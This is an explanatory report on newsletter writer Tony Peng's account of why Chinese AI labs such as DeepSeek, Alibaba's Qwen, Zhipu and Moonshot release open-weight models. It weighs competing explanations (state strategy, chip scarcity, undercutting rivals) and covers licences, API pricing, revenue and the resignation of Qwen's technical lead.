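# Tony Peng on why Chinese AI labs release open weights

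## Tony Peng, the Chinese labs and what open weights are

Tony Peng writes *Recode China AI*, an English-language newsletter about Chinese artificial-intelligence companies. He often writes about why so many of them publish the weights of their language models, the trained numbers that make a model work, for anyone to download for free. He says the labs first did this to win goodwill among developers and now do it to compete with American firms abroad, while they face growing pressure to earn money.

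The part about goodwill and competition comes from Peng's late February 2026 post, *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up*. Peng wrote that three years earlier, the labs wanted to be noticed and to contribute to the developer community, and competing internationally "was not really on the table". The three-year figure is approximate, because Alibaba's first chatbot model, from April 2023, was closed, and by Peng's account the company's open models broke through only late that year.

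On the *Recode China AI* page of Reletter, a newsletter directory, Peng describes himself as a former AI reporter and the former global head of communications at Baidu, the Chinese search company. Baidu favored proprietary models for years. Its chief executive was among their strongest Chinese advocates, according to *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025). In June 2025, the company reversed itself and released its ERNIE 4.5 models openly. Peng had put the plan in a headline that February.

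Peng once spoke for Baidu, which long favoured closed models, and he now writes about its competitors. His posts from early 2026 mention Baidu only in passing and do not read as advocacy for it. His communications background may show in what he counts as evidence. When he argues that the labs are now aiming at foreign customers, he cites their polished release blogs and demos and their fluent English on X.

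Peng has never set out the argument in a single piece. His views are spread over news analysis, mostly written within days of a release or a resignation, and a claim about open weights often takes up only a few sentences of a post. Most of the argument appears in three posts. *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up* reviews four new Chinese models and closes with what they have in common. *DeepSeek's Next Move* (2026), from about 2 March, is largely a technical preview of a model that DeepSeek had yet to release. Peng first wrote it for Michael Spencer's newsletter, *AI Supremacy*. *Alibaba Qwen's Lead Just Stepped Down. Is China's Open-Source Moment at Risk?* (2026) is the most explicit about money. Peng published it about 4 March, the day after the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models resigned.

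Peng's weekly digests from the autumn, such as *DeepSeek Ships V4.1-Flash, Enflame Goes Public, and Anthropic's New Accusation* (2026), open with a notice that an AI agent drafts most of the text and that he checks and edits it. They are good evidence of what happened in a given week, but weaker evidence of what Peng thinks than his spring posts, which he wrote in the first person.

### Weights, licences and APIs

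A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers and a fairly short program for combining them. Training adjusts the numbers over trillions of pieces of text until the model predicts text well. The finished numbers, called the weights, contain whatever the model has learned.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers. Customers use the model through an app or an API, an interface that lets their programs send text and get text back. They normally pay by the token, a piece of text that is often only part of a word. The developer of an open-weight model instead posts the weights on a site such as Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, and anyone with enough hardware can run the model privately.

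According to a columnist in the Taipei Times (2026), Cursor, an American company that makes software for programmers, disclosed in March 2026 that it had built its Composer 2 model partly on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Beijing lab Moonshot. A company that has downloaded a model's weights can change them by training the model further on its own data. It can then run the altered model on machines of its choosing and charge what it likes. An API customer can write better prompts or, at most, buy whatever tuning service the developer sells, and the tuned model stays on the developer's servers. The developer can also raise the price of an API or shut it down, but a downloaded copy keeps working.

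Open weights also appeal to users who want control over their data, because they can run the model in-house without sending documents to anyone. This seems to have mattered a good deal to Chinese officials. According to one report that Meinhardt and colleagues cite, at least 72 local government agencies had built localised versions of DeepSeek's models into their systems by March 2025.

Running a large open-weight model takes a lot of hardware, though. Kimi K2.5 has about 1.04 trillion weights. At one byte each, they fill roughly a terabyte of memory, far more than any single graphics chip holds. Moonshot, like most of its rivals, uses a design called mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a small part of the model, about 32 billion weights or 3% of the total for K2.5. This reduces the arithmetic per token, but all the weights must still be loaded because different tokens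 use different parts of the model. Many people who use open-weight models therefore pay for a hosted copy through an API, as they would with a closed model, instead of downloading the weights. Openness still benefits them by giving them a choice of hosts.

"Open source" is in principle a stricter term than "open weight". Many in the field hold that a model is open source only if its developer also shares the training data and training code, so that others could rebuild it. Few developers do. Meinhardt and colleagues profile four Chinese model families and list weights, architecture and code as released, but not training data. Someone who downloads such a model can change it freely but cannot inspect what it learned from or repeat the training.

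Common usage ignores the distinction between open source and open weights. People's Daily, in *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), said that for AI models "open source" mainly means open weights. When President Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" at a Shanghai conference in 2026, Scientific American objected that such rhetoric blurs the two. Peng uses the terms interchangeably, and the "open-source moment" in his March headline refers to open weights. The difference matters little to his argument, which is about why a company would give away the weights, the expensive part.

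The licence determines what a downloader may lawfully do with a model. The MIT License, which DeepSeek chose for R1 and Zhipu for GLM-4.5, permits almost any use, including modification and resale. Apache 2.0, which Alibaba chose for Qwen3, is about as permissive and adds an explicit grant of patent rights, so users need not fear being sued over patented techniques in the model. Moonshot released Kimi K2 under a modified MIT licence that requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to credit the model. Meta wrote its own corporate licence for Llama. *China's Structural Advantage in Open Source AI*, an essay in Kevin Xu's newsletter *Interconnected*, counts this difference in the Chinese labs' favour.

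The Chinese terms were not always so loose. DeepSeek's December 2024 licence for V3 limited redistribution and large-scale commercial use, and Alibaba restricted two of its Qwen2.5 models the same year. Both companies relaxed their terms in 2025, as their models improved. If wide adoption is itself a way of competing, this fits Peng's account better than a simple story in which the labs were generous at first and commercial later.

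### The five labs

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, which funded it. Liang Wenfeng founded the company and runs it. For most of its history it had no outside investors to satisfy, but by October 2026 it was raising at least $12 billion in a round that Tencent backed, according to Peng's digest *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (2026).

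Qwen, by far the broadest of the Chinese model families, belongs to Alibaba, the e-commerce group that is also China's leading cloud provider. By January 2026 Alibaba had released nearly 400 Qwen models, and outside developers had made more than 180,000 modified versions of them, by Peng's count. Unlike DeepSeek or Zhipu, Alibaba owns a large cloud business that rents customers the computing power these models need.

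Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad, came out of Tsinghua University in Beijing and makes the GLM models. Its backers include Alibaba, Tencent and state entities. Moonshot, also in Beijing and part-funded by Alibaba and Tencent, makes Kimi. In November 2026 it released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which People's Daily called the largest open model in the world. MiniMax makes the M series of models, as well as consumer products such as the chat app Talkie and the video generator Hailuo.

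Zhipu and MiniMax both trade in Hong Kong, and their share prices give some idea of how directly these companies compete. Both stocks fell by roughly 8% to 9% on the day in April 2026 when DeepSeek released its V4 model (Quartz, 2026).

### From Llama to the releases of February 2026

Chinese developers started out behind their American competitors. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China, and a month later OpenAI released ChatGPT. Many Chinese labs responded by building on Meta's open-weight model, Llama, or on its architecture.

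People easily confuse these two kinds of borrowing, as an episode from November 2023 shows. TechNode (2023) reported that a developer on Hugging Face had noticed that Yi, a model from the Beijing start-up 01.AI, had exactly the same structure as Llama, with two components renamed. The start-up replied that it had drawn on the best public results and on the proven structure of GPT. When the *New York Times* later presented Yi as fundamentally indebted to Meta, the non-profit research group EleutherAI answered that the newspaper had misread the evidence and that 01.AI had followed ordinary practice. An architecture is a plan for arranging the numbers in a model. A lab that adopts another's plan still has to train its own weights, which accounts for most of the cost, so the early debt to Llama was real but smaller than the word "copy" suggests.

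Alibaba's Qwen began that year as a side project alongside a closed model, Tongyi Qianwen, and soon outgrew it. DeepSeek released V2 in May 2024 and V3 that December. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a model trained to reason step by step before it answers. A week later Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, suffered the largest one-day loss of value in American stock-market history. R1 was not the best model for every purpose, but Meinhardt and colleagues say it appealed because it was free to use and adapt, cheap to run and good enough for many tasks.

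Peng calls 2025 a watershed. He argues that DeepSeek's R1 and V3 models discredited several beliefs, including that a competitive model must cost hundreds of millions of dollars and that only Silicon Valley had the people to train one. He adds that DeepSeek published its methods along with its weights, and that other Chinese labs spent less on trial and error because they adopted its training recipes.

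Alibaba then released Qwen3 in April 2025, Baidu opened ERNIE 4.5 in June, and Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 followed in July. In September, Qwen overtook Llama as the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face. By early December, 22 models from five Chinese labs ranked above the best American open model on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users vote on competing answers. Meinhardt and colleagues warn that such leaderboards can be gamed, though a margin this large would take a great deal of gaming.

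In the weeks before Chinese New Year on 17 February 2026, nearly every leading Chinese lab rushed to release a flagship model. Peng attributes the rush to a rumour that DeepSeek's V4 would appear before the holiday, since no rival wanted to release after it. He picked out four open-weight models: Zhipu's GLM-5, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus and MiniMax's M2.5. He judged GLM-5 the best of them because it ranked first among open models in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines the results of several tests. He put the Chinese labs within three months of the top American models.

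GLM-5 is also a good example of the borrowing that Peng describes. In 2023 a Chinese lab that needed a proven design turned to Meta, but by 2026 it could use one from DeepSeek, in Hangzhou. GLM-5 has 744 billion weights, of which 40 billion are active for any one token, and it uses a DeepSeek technique called sparse attention. Ordinarily a model compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. DeepSeek's method adds a small component that takes little computation and picks out the earlier tokens most likely to matter (2,048 of them in DeepSeek's own version). The model then attends closely only to those. For Zhipu this cut the computation needed for long texts by a factor of 1.5 to 2.

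DeepSeek itself missed the holiday. In a post in early March, Peng relayed an expectation that V4 would arrive that week, but it came out on 24 April. By then Alibaba and Zhipu had begun offering some new models only as hosted services, as ChinaTalk reported in *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source*. Peng had given the February flagships "a shelf life of months at best", which was about right, since Zhipu released GLM-5.4 and Alibaba released Qwen4-Max in November 2026, according to Xinhua's review of that month's AI news, *综述丨模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026).

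## Why Chinese labs release their weights

A flagship model is expensive to train and soon goes out of date, so a lab needs a reason to give one away. Peng suggests four reasons in his spring 2026 posts but does not rank them.

### Peng's four motives

The earliest reason, from *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up*, is goodwill among developers. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, gave a similar reason in a 2024 interview, calling open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and saying that it earned the company respect. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026), a survey of explanations written for an Indian think tank, quotes the interview.

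Respect can also help a company commercially, though. In *Two Loops*, a staff paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, Luong (2026) observes that a widely downloaded model helps a new company attract staff, investors and customers. So Peng probably distinguishes too sharply between an early, generous period and a later, commercial one.

By February 2026, Peng thought the labs were seeking customers abroad. In the same post, he points out that they launch their models in English and compare them directly with GPT, Gemini and Claude. His strongest evidence is Moonshot's disclosure that its overseas API revenue had quadrupled since November 2025, although he gives no starting figure.

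All this shows that the labs want foreign customers, but it doesn't explain why they release their weights, since OpenAI sells worldwide without doing so. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, gave a reason in an August 2025 interview that Kotasthane and colleagues also cite. He said a start-up that wants to build a legal assistant can train its own specialised version of Kimi K2. In his view, releasing the weights did not help Moonshot improve the underlying model, but it did help the company find customers like that start-up.

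The third motive Peng gives is pressure from DeepSeek. In *Alibaba Qwen's Lead Just Stepped Down*, he writes that a weaker lab's closed model has no value as long as DeepSeek offers its own model for free. Few customers will pay when they can get a model at least as good for free, so the weaker lab earns little by keeping its weights closed and loses the attention that a release would bring.

Two companies seem to have behaved this way. Baidu and Moonshot both moved from mostly closed models towards open release between February and July 2025, according to Hugging Face's *One Year Since the "DeepSeek Moment"*, and Fortune (2025) described Baidu's decision as a major strategic shift after DeepSeek's rise. In March 2024, Moonshot's Yang had said that a company with a leading model would very likely be irrational to open it and that laggards might do so "to stir things up", but Moonshot released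 K2 openly sixteen months later.

DeepSeek's example cannot explain how the practice began, because open Chinese models already outnumbered closed ones in 2023, well before R1, according to Luong's count using data from the research group Epoch AI. Peng uses the argument only to explain why labs stay open. It also applies only to labs whose models are no better than DeepSeek's, because a lab with a clearly better model could sell it.

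The last motive, from *DeepSeek's Next Move*, is shared learning. DeepSeek's published recipes help explain how other labs caught up so cheaply, but they explain less well why those labs publish. A lab can read DeepSeek's papers and still keep its own weights private, so shared learning is a motive for publishing only if each lab expects to get something back.

Some labs do get something in return for releasing their weights. DeepSeek built R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a smaller reasoning model, on Alibaba's Qwen. Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI, compares the Chinese labs to a study group whose members cannot win with closed models, so they build on one another's releases. Grace Shao, who writes the newsletter *AI Proem*, went further in a post after DeepSeek released V4, titled *DeepSeek's V4 makes Chinese AI labs look like one mega-lab* (2026). But nobody can make a lab contribute, and Yang's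 remark that openness did not improve his base model counts against the idea that labs publish to get something in return.

### DeepSeek, Qwen and Zhipu

Peng calls DeepSeek the "wild card" because it has the money to keep giving models away. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped* says there were early doubts that poorer start-ups could copy DeepSeek's approach, but Moonshot dispelled them with K2. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, has said that his company's AI team responded to DeepSeek's breakthrough by cancelling their holiday travel and sleeping at the office until they had shipped a competitive model.

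Peng says least about DeepSeek's own motive. DeepSeek cannot be responding to pressure that it creates itself, and its funding explains only why it can afford to release its weights. That leaves the reasons its founder, Liang, gave in 2024, which were respect and a belief that any advantage from closed models is temporary. If the leading lab's openness depends largely on its founder's outlook, so does the pressure on other labs, which makes Peng's third motive more fragile than it looks.

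Qwen started as a side project beside Alibaba's closed model. Peng guesses that Alibaba judged the team by its Hugging Face downloads and the number of models that outsiders derived from its work, which would have given the team a strong reason to release its weights.

Alibaba also had a commercial reason, which Peng hardly discusses. Tsai has said that open source benefits the company because it increases demand for AI, and therefore for the computing power that Alibaba's cloud business rents out. In February 2026 he said that companies that only develop models struggle to make money from open source, while those that also own the cloud and the applications do not. Moonshot has no comparable business. Even at Alibaba, the arrangement became harder to sustain once Qwen grew too important to be a side project. Peng reports that by March 2026 the company expected Qwen to support sales.

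Zhipu has benefited from other labs' openness. GLM-5 uses several of DeepSeek's designs besides sparse attention, including a method of compressing what the model stores about earlier tokens. Peng also notes, from Zhipu's technical report, that its researchers tuned GLM-5 to run on chips from Huawei, Cambricon and Baidu's Kunlunxin. Zhipu particularly needs these chips because the US government put it on the Entity List in January 2025, so American suppliers need a licence to sell to it. Tuning an open model for several makes of chip also lets more companies host it.

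Releasing open weights has not deterred investors. Fortune (2026) reported that Zhipu's shares had risen more than 1,100% by mid-July 2026, after its GLM-5.2 model drew wide attention in June.

### Chips and the state in Peng's posts

Peng writes a good deal about chips and some about politics, and he usually distinguishes his own analysis from what he has read elsewhere.

The claim that shortages shape Chinese models is Peng's own. In *DeepSeek's Next Move*, he goes through DeepSeek's designs in order and argues that limits on chips, memory and computing power influenced each one. DeepSeek could not simply add hardware, so it found ways for each token to use less of the model.

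Peng's account of state pressure comes from the Financial Times, which reported that DeepSeek first tried to train R2, the planned successor to R1, on Huawei's Ascend chips, partly because the government wanted companies to rely less on American hardware. The training runs kept failing. The chips were unstable and exchanged data slowly, and their software was immature. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and kept the Huawei chips for inference. Peng presents this as an alternative to other reports that Liang delayed the model because he was dissatisfied with the results.

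Peng's account of early access to V4 is also second-hand, and he marks it with "reportedly". Before the release, DeepSeek let Huawei and Cambricon work on making the model run well on their chips but did not give Nvidia or AMD the same chance. The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its 'Sputnik moment'* calls this a reversal of normal practice, and credits the story of the work with Huawei and Cambricon to Reuters, which cited The Information. Peng's own interpretation is that DeepSeek was deliberately strengthening its ties with Chinese chipmakers. This is plausible, but the favour was small, because anyone could download the weights after release and Nvidia's engineers could start work then.

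Later accounts disagree about which chips DeepSeek used to train V4. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek said it had used Ascend chips. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* says that the company still trained the model on Nvidia chips, and that Huawei confirmed on release day that its Ascend systems could support it. ChinaTalk's version fits better with the trouble over R2. But training a large model on Ascend chips is possible. In a June 2025 post, Peng described how Huawei had trained a model with 718 billion weights on more than 6,000 of them.

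In these episodes, Peng reports the state taking an interest only in which chips a lab uses. He doesn't say that Beijing told any lab to publish its weights.

### The case for a state strategy

Others see a much larger role for the state in the releases. Luong describes two feedback loops. In the digital loop, a lab releases a model, outsiders adapt it, and other labs use what they learn to build the next model. In the physical loop, factories, warehouses and robot makers adopt the free models and generate data that isn't available on the web, which developers use to improve the models. Luong gives the example of a Guangdong factory where AI inspection of camera images cut equipment repair rates by 20% and saved more than a million renminbi (about $140,000) a year.

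On this view, free weights are an industrial input, like cheap electricity. China's advantage is in manufacturing, so the country gains from cheap, widely used models even if the labs that make them earn almost nothing. American chip controls would do little to stop the physical loop, because a small inspection model does not need the best chips.

Luong also has evidence of official support for open-source AI. China's 2017 AI plan promoted open-source platforms, and later national plans also promoted open source. Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have put millions into open-source AI, some provinces have offered to halve cloud providers' power bills, and the government subsidises the use of models through APIs. The number of open Chinese models rose from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025.

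The state might not have to order labs to release their weights. Kotasthane and colleagues argue that China's state-dominated banks and capital controls produce a vast supply of cheap money, which has financed far more AI companies than the market can support. By early 2026, Chinese regulators had registered 820 language models. With so many competitors, prices fall towards zero, and a company that cannot charge for its model may as well give it away. Cheap capital led to the same overproduction in solar panels and electric cars.

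The argument is weakest where it infers that state support caused the growth in open models. Luong writes that this growth corresponds with state funding and policy, but ChatGPT, Llama and the chip controls arrived in the same years and could also explain it. The paper is also inconsistent. Kotasthane and colleagues quote its conclusion that the open approach is "a coherent doctrine" and not a second-best response to chip controls, but its introduction says that whether China chose the approach or was forced into it is "an open question".

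Xi Jinping's speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 is weaker evidence than the headlines suggested. The official English text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026), has one sentence on open source, which mentions a "historic opportunity to encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". The rest covers safety, international governance and help for developing countries, including 5,000 training places. Semafor's *Xi Jinping casts himself as leader of new AI world order* (2026) reported that he vowed to challenge American dominance by releasing open-source models, but the official text contains no such vow.

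Sheehan (2026) notes in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* that Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative contained a very similar line. He had expected a stronger endorsement if Beijing were fully committed to open models, and he thought the closing passage on adapting to changed circumstances left room to change course.

### The case from scarce chips

Shao and Graylin (2026), in *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs China*, argue that private companies were adapting to a shortage of hardware, not following a grand strategy. Training a model takes a fixed number of chips, which a lab can acquire over time, but serving it takes more chips as the number of users grows. A lab with enough chips to train a model but not to serve it can publish the weights and let cloud companies abroad serve it. The lab gives up some revenue, but it gains users it could not have served itself and avoids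 building expensive data centres.

The launch of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 fits this account closely. Three days after unveiling the model, the company ran short of computing power and stopped taking new subscriptions, but it still planned to publish the weights by the end of the month. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American, in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, that opening a model lets a lab "unlock all that extra compute capacity" that others have paid for. DeepSeek had a similar problem with V4. The Council on Foreign Relations considered the model's low price irrelevant as long as the company could not serve large numbers of customers.

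Kotasthane and colleagues call this explanation a myth. They argue that if a chip shortage led labs to release their weights, labs with few chips would open their models and labs with many would keep theirs closed. Yet Alibaba has the largest cloud in China and publishes the most, and Meta opened Llama without facing export controls. They also point to reports of idle capacity in Chinese data centres.

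They are right that scarcity cannot be the whole explanation, and Chan says the same. But calling it a "myth" goes too far. Idle chips in a remote province did not help Moonshot in July. Alibaba has a separate reason to publish because it rents out computing power, so its behaviour is weak evidence of what drives a start-up that has none to rent. Alibaba had shortages too. According to Peng, the head of its AI lab told staff in March 2026 that resources were tight.

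### The case from undercutting

OpenAI and Anthropic depend on charging for access to models that nobody else has. A free model that is good enough for most work can hurt them, even if it is no better than theirs, because customers can then refuse to pay the higher price. Lower prices would leave the American companies with less money for research and make them easier to catch. Shao and Graylin report that some American commentators have likened this to dumping, the practice of selling abroad below cost to drive out competitors.

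Yang's remark about laggards who want "to stir things up" suggests that Chinese founders understood the tactic. But it is a weak motive for any one lab, because Moonshot would bear the entire cost of a release while every competitor of OpenAI would share the benefit. It makes more sense for a government, or for a company like Alibaba that earns its money elsewhere. A free Chinese model may also well hurt other Chinese businesses first, since the labs compete more fiercely with each other than with the Americans, as Kevin Xu writes in *China's Structural Advantage in Open Source AI*. Peng's point about DeepSeek describes the same mechanism inside China.

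### Who decides

Most of these explanations are compatible. The main disagreement is over whether the companies or the state decide to make a model open, which determines who could reverse the decision.

The order of events suggests that the companies moved first and official support followed. Open models already outnumbered closed ones in 2023, when official encouragement was limited to general language in plans and the line in Xi's initiative. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and China's leaders were "seemingly surprised", according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). They then invited AI founders to high-level Party meetings and urged local governments to adopt the technology faster. In March 2025 the national planning agency said it aimed to develop a system of open-source models. That summer, a year before Xi spoke in Shanghai, the government approved its "AI+" plan, which promotes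 such models.

Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who works on open models, concludes in Interconnects' *On China's open source AI trajectory* (2025) that companies probably set the strategy to catch up with American rivals and win market share quickly. He thinks the government adopted it once it had succeeded. He overstates the case a little when he calls AI a fringe issue for Beijing before DeepSeek, given the 2017 plan. But Beijing's strong backing for open models came after the early releases, so it cannot have caused them, though it may well be sustaining the later ones. Kotasthane and colleagues similarly suggest that Beijing could have amplified a trend it did not start.

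Future behaviour should separate the explanations better than speeches do.

| Explanation | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Peng's: reputation, foreign customers and pressure from DeepSeek | Labs close when they pull ahead of DeepSeek, or soon after DeepSeek closes | Weaker labs close and keep their customers while DeepSeek stays open |
| State strategy | Subsidies that depend on open release; labs that open or close together after official instructions | Labs close for commercial reasons while official policy still favours openness |
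| Scarce chips | Labs close as they obtain more computing power | Labs close while still short of it |
| Undercutting American labs | Internal plans that name this aim; releases that continue at a loss with no other benefit | Labs stop releasing as soon as they can charge for their models |

The hosted-only models that Alibaba and Zhipu were offering by the spring of 2026 already provide some evidence of this kind. Official policy still favoured open source, so the government probably did not tell the two companies to withhold their weights. Access to chips does not explain the decision well either, because Alibaba has more computing power than any other Chinese lab, while Zhipu was reportedly restricting use for lack of it, according to Hugging Face's *Architectural Choices in China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem*. But both companies needed to earn more from their models.

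## Prices, developers and whether the labs can afford to continue

Chinese labs need more revenue but are known for charging very little. Peng's explanation for the low prices is mostly technical, and it fits small models better than the flagship models of late 2026.

### Why the models are cheap to run

In *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up*, Peng calls sparsity, the principle behind mixture of experts, "the new default". Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus uses only 17 billion of its 397 billion weights (about 4%) for each token, and GLM-5 uses about 5%. Each active weight requires roughly one multiplication and one addition, so Qwen3.5-Plus needs about a twenty-third of the arithmetic of an equally large model that uses all its weights. The saving in money is smaller because the inactive weights still take up memory.

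Alibaba also made long texts cheaper to process. Some layers of Qwen3.5-Plus keep a running memory of the preceding text and update it with each token, instead of comparing each token with every earlier one. Ordinary attention layers in between let the model look up exact passages. By Peng's figures, Qwen3.5-Plus generates text 8.6 times as fast as the older Qwen3-Max with 32,000 tokens of context, and 19 times as fast with 256,000.

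These savings matter most for agents, programs in which a model works through a task in many steps. An agent reads files, runs tools and rereads its own history, and Peng estimates that it can use 10 to 100 times as many tokens as an ordinary query. At that rate, a saving of one cent on a chatbot's answer becomes ten cents to a dollar on an agent's task. This is why he calls the price gap with American models "structural".

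Open weights also push prices down by letting other companies sell access to the same model, which Peng mentions only in passing. On 5 October 2026, ModelIndex.ai's *Kimi K3 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 26 providers of Moonshot's Kimi K3. The lowest prices were $0.652 per million input tokens and $9 per million output tokens, while Moonshot charged roughly $3 and $15. Some cheap hosts performed poorly, including one that took almost a minute to start answering and then produced seven tokens a second. But a developer cannot charge much more than a competent rival host, and when customers switch, the host gets the revenue.

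### The same job at different prices

An agent fixing a piece of software might read 2 million tokens and write 200,000. On Alibaba's cloud in mainland China, Qwen3.5-Plus cost ¥0.8 per million input tokens and ¥4.8 per million output tokens in February, so the job would have cost ¥1.60 plus ¥0.96, or ¥2.56. The table compares this with the cost of the same job on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many hosted models, and with the cost of using several newer models. None of the figures includes discounts.

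| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus, mainland China | ¥0.8 | ¥4.8 | ¥2.56 (about $0.37) |
| Qwen3.5-Plus, OpenRouter | $0.40 | $2.40 | $1.28 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | $0.15 | $0.60 | $0.42 |
| Qwen3.8-Max, mainland China | ¥12 | ¥36 | ¥31.20 (about $4.50) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $2 | $10 | $6.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $12.00 |

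The Qwen3.8-Max prices come from *阿里正式发布Qwen3.8 其中最大尺寸模型Qwen3.8-Max预计下周开源* (Zhu, 2026), the DeepSeek and Kimi prices from *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (Huxiu, 2026), and the Opus prices from *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026).

Sparse design explains only part of this. The same model, Qwen3.5-Plus, cost about three and a half times as much on OpenRouter as in mainland China. Alibaba's low domestic price is therefore probably due in part to competition in a market where, as Peng notes, most consumer chatbots are free. Qwen3.8-Max has 5.6 times as many active weights as Qwen3.5-Plus, but the job costs about twelve times as much. The comparison is rough because the two models belong to different tiers, but Alibaba is clearly charging for more than the extra computation.

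The gap between Chinese and American prices has also narrowed for flagship models. In April, Fortune reported that DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens, against $30 for OpenAI's competing model and $25 for Anthropic's. By October, Moonshot's flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, cost exactly as much per token as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, as the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Chinese labs still sell very cheap models, such as DeepSeek's Flash.

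List prices can mislead, because models need different numbers of tokens for the same task. According to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, that model generated 150 million tokens on the testing company's standard evaluations, at an average of $2.11 per task. The page for Anthropic's model, *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*, gives 260 million tokens and $5.98 per task. Kimi therefore cost about a third as much as Opus per task, rather than the half that list prices suggest, and scored 55 to Opus's 58. Opus was running at its highest effort setting, though, and would have used fewer tokens at a lower one.

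A cheap model may not save money on a particular job. Huxiu describes a user who asked K3.1 Pro for a basic 3D game and used up a five-hour allowance in about ten minutes without getting a result. The savings are also small if someone has to run the model again or fix its work.

### Downloads and paying customers

Peng reports that developers had downloaded Qwen models from Hugging Face more than 700 million times by January 2026. In August, Parekh (2026) put Qwen's downloads above three billion in *China's AI Academics turned Super Entrepreneurs*. The two totals may cover different sites, so downloads may not have quadrupled in seven months, but Qwen was clearly still spreading.

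Downloads and adoption are not revenue. A server that reinstalls a model every night adds to the download count, and a company that runs a model on its own machines pays no API fees. Cursor built a commercial product on Kimi K2.5, but most of what its customers pay need not go to Moonshot. Even the special terms for the largest commercial users in Moonshot's earlier K2 licence required only attribution.

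Some labs have nevertheless found paying customers. Peng reported that Zhipu raised the price of its coding subscription by 30% days after releasing GLM-5 in February, and that its shares rose more than 40% in a single day. He called the early commercial signs "modest but real", citing mainly the growth in Moonshot's overseas API revenue.

Moonshot's sales have since grown rapidly. Its annual recurring revenue passed $100 million after it released K2.5, according to CnTechPost's *Moonshot releases and open-sources latest model Kimi K2.6* (2026). Huxiu, citing Bloomberg, reports that the figure was $300 million in June and more than $1 billion by August, and could reach $2 billion by the end of the year. Annual recurring revenue projects the current rate of sales over a full year, so Moonshot had not collected a billion dollars. The figure also excludes costs, which are high for a model this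 size. But Moonshot promised and released the weights of K3 during this growth, so open weights evidently did not stop customers from paying. It is impossible to tell whether a closed K3 would have earned more.

American labs have meanwhile cut prices too. Franzen reported that Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 on 22 September at 20% less per token than Opus 5, and that the company said typical workloads would cost about 40% less because the model also used fewer tokens. OpenAI halved API prices with GPT-6 Sol and Luna at about the same time, according to a headline on iClarified, which published Levytam's *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5.5 With Lower Prices and Faster Output* (2026). Chinese competition may have encouraged these cuts, but more efficient models would have allowed them anyway.

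Anthropic's less conspicuous price cut, on cached input, may matter more for agents. An agent resends much of the same text at every step, and a host can store its earlier work on that text and charge less for it. Anthropic cut its price for this cached input from $0.50 to $0.20 per million tokens. K3.1 Pro also costs $0.20 after its 90% cache discount, so Moonshot has no price advantage over Opus for text that an agent rereads.

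DeepSeek's low prices also put pressure on other Chinese labs. In *DeepSeek's V4 makes Chinese AI labs look like one mega-lab*, Grace Shao considers the pressure on Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot real but thinks it may be temporary, because they can copy DeepSeek's techniques and lower their own costs.

### Lin Junyang's departure

Alibaba's treatment of Qwen shows how these pressures can affect a research team. Lin Junyang, Qwen's 32-year-old technical lead, resigned on 3 March 2026. His team had just released a well-received set of small models, and his resignation surprised the company's leaders, according to the Chinese outlet LatePost. Yu Bowen, who led the later stages of Qwen's training, also left.

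Peng lists several possible causes but says none is confirmed. Alibaba was breaking up a self-contained team into separate groups for pre-training, post-training, text and multimodal work, which would have left Lin in charge of much less. It had also recruited Zhou Hao from Google DeepMind to replace Yu, and Lin reportedly did not accept the new arrangement easily. At a staff meeting, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, apologised for communicating poorly about limits on computing power.

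Peng himself thinks Qwen had become too successful for its old targets. He writes that counts of downloads and derivatives "no longer cut it" once Alibaba wanted Qwen to bring in business customers and consumers. Alibaba had spent ¥3 billion promoting its Qwen app over the New Year holiday but still trailed ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao. ByteDance was also taking business from Alibaba's cloud. Peng thinks this kind of pressure can be "brutal and destabilizing" for researchers whose priority is open source.

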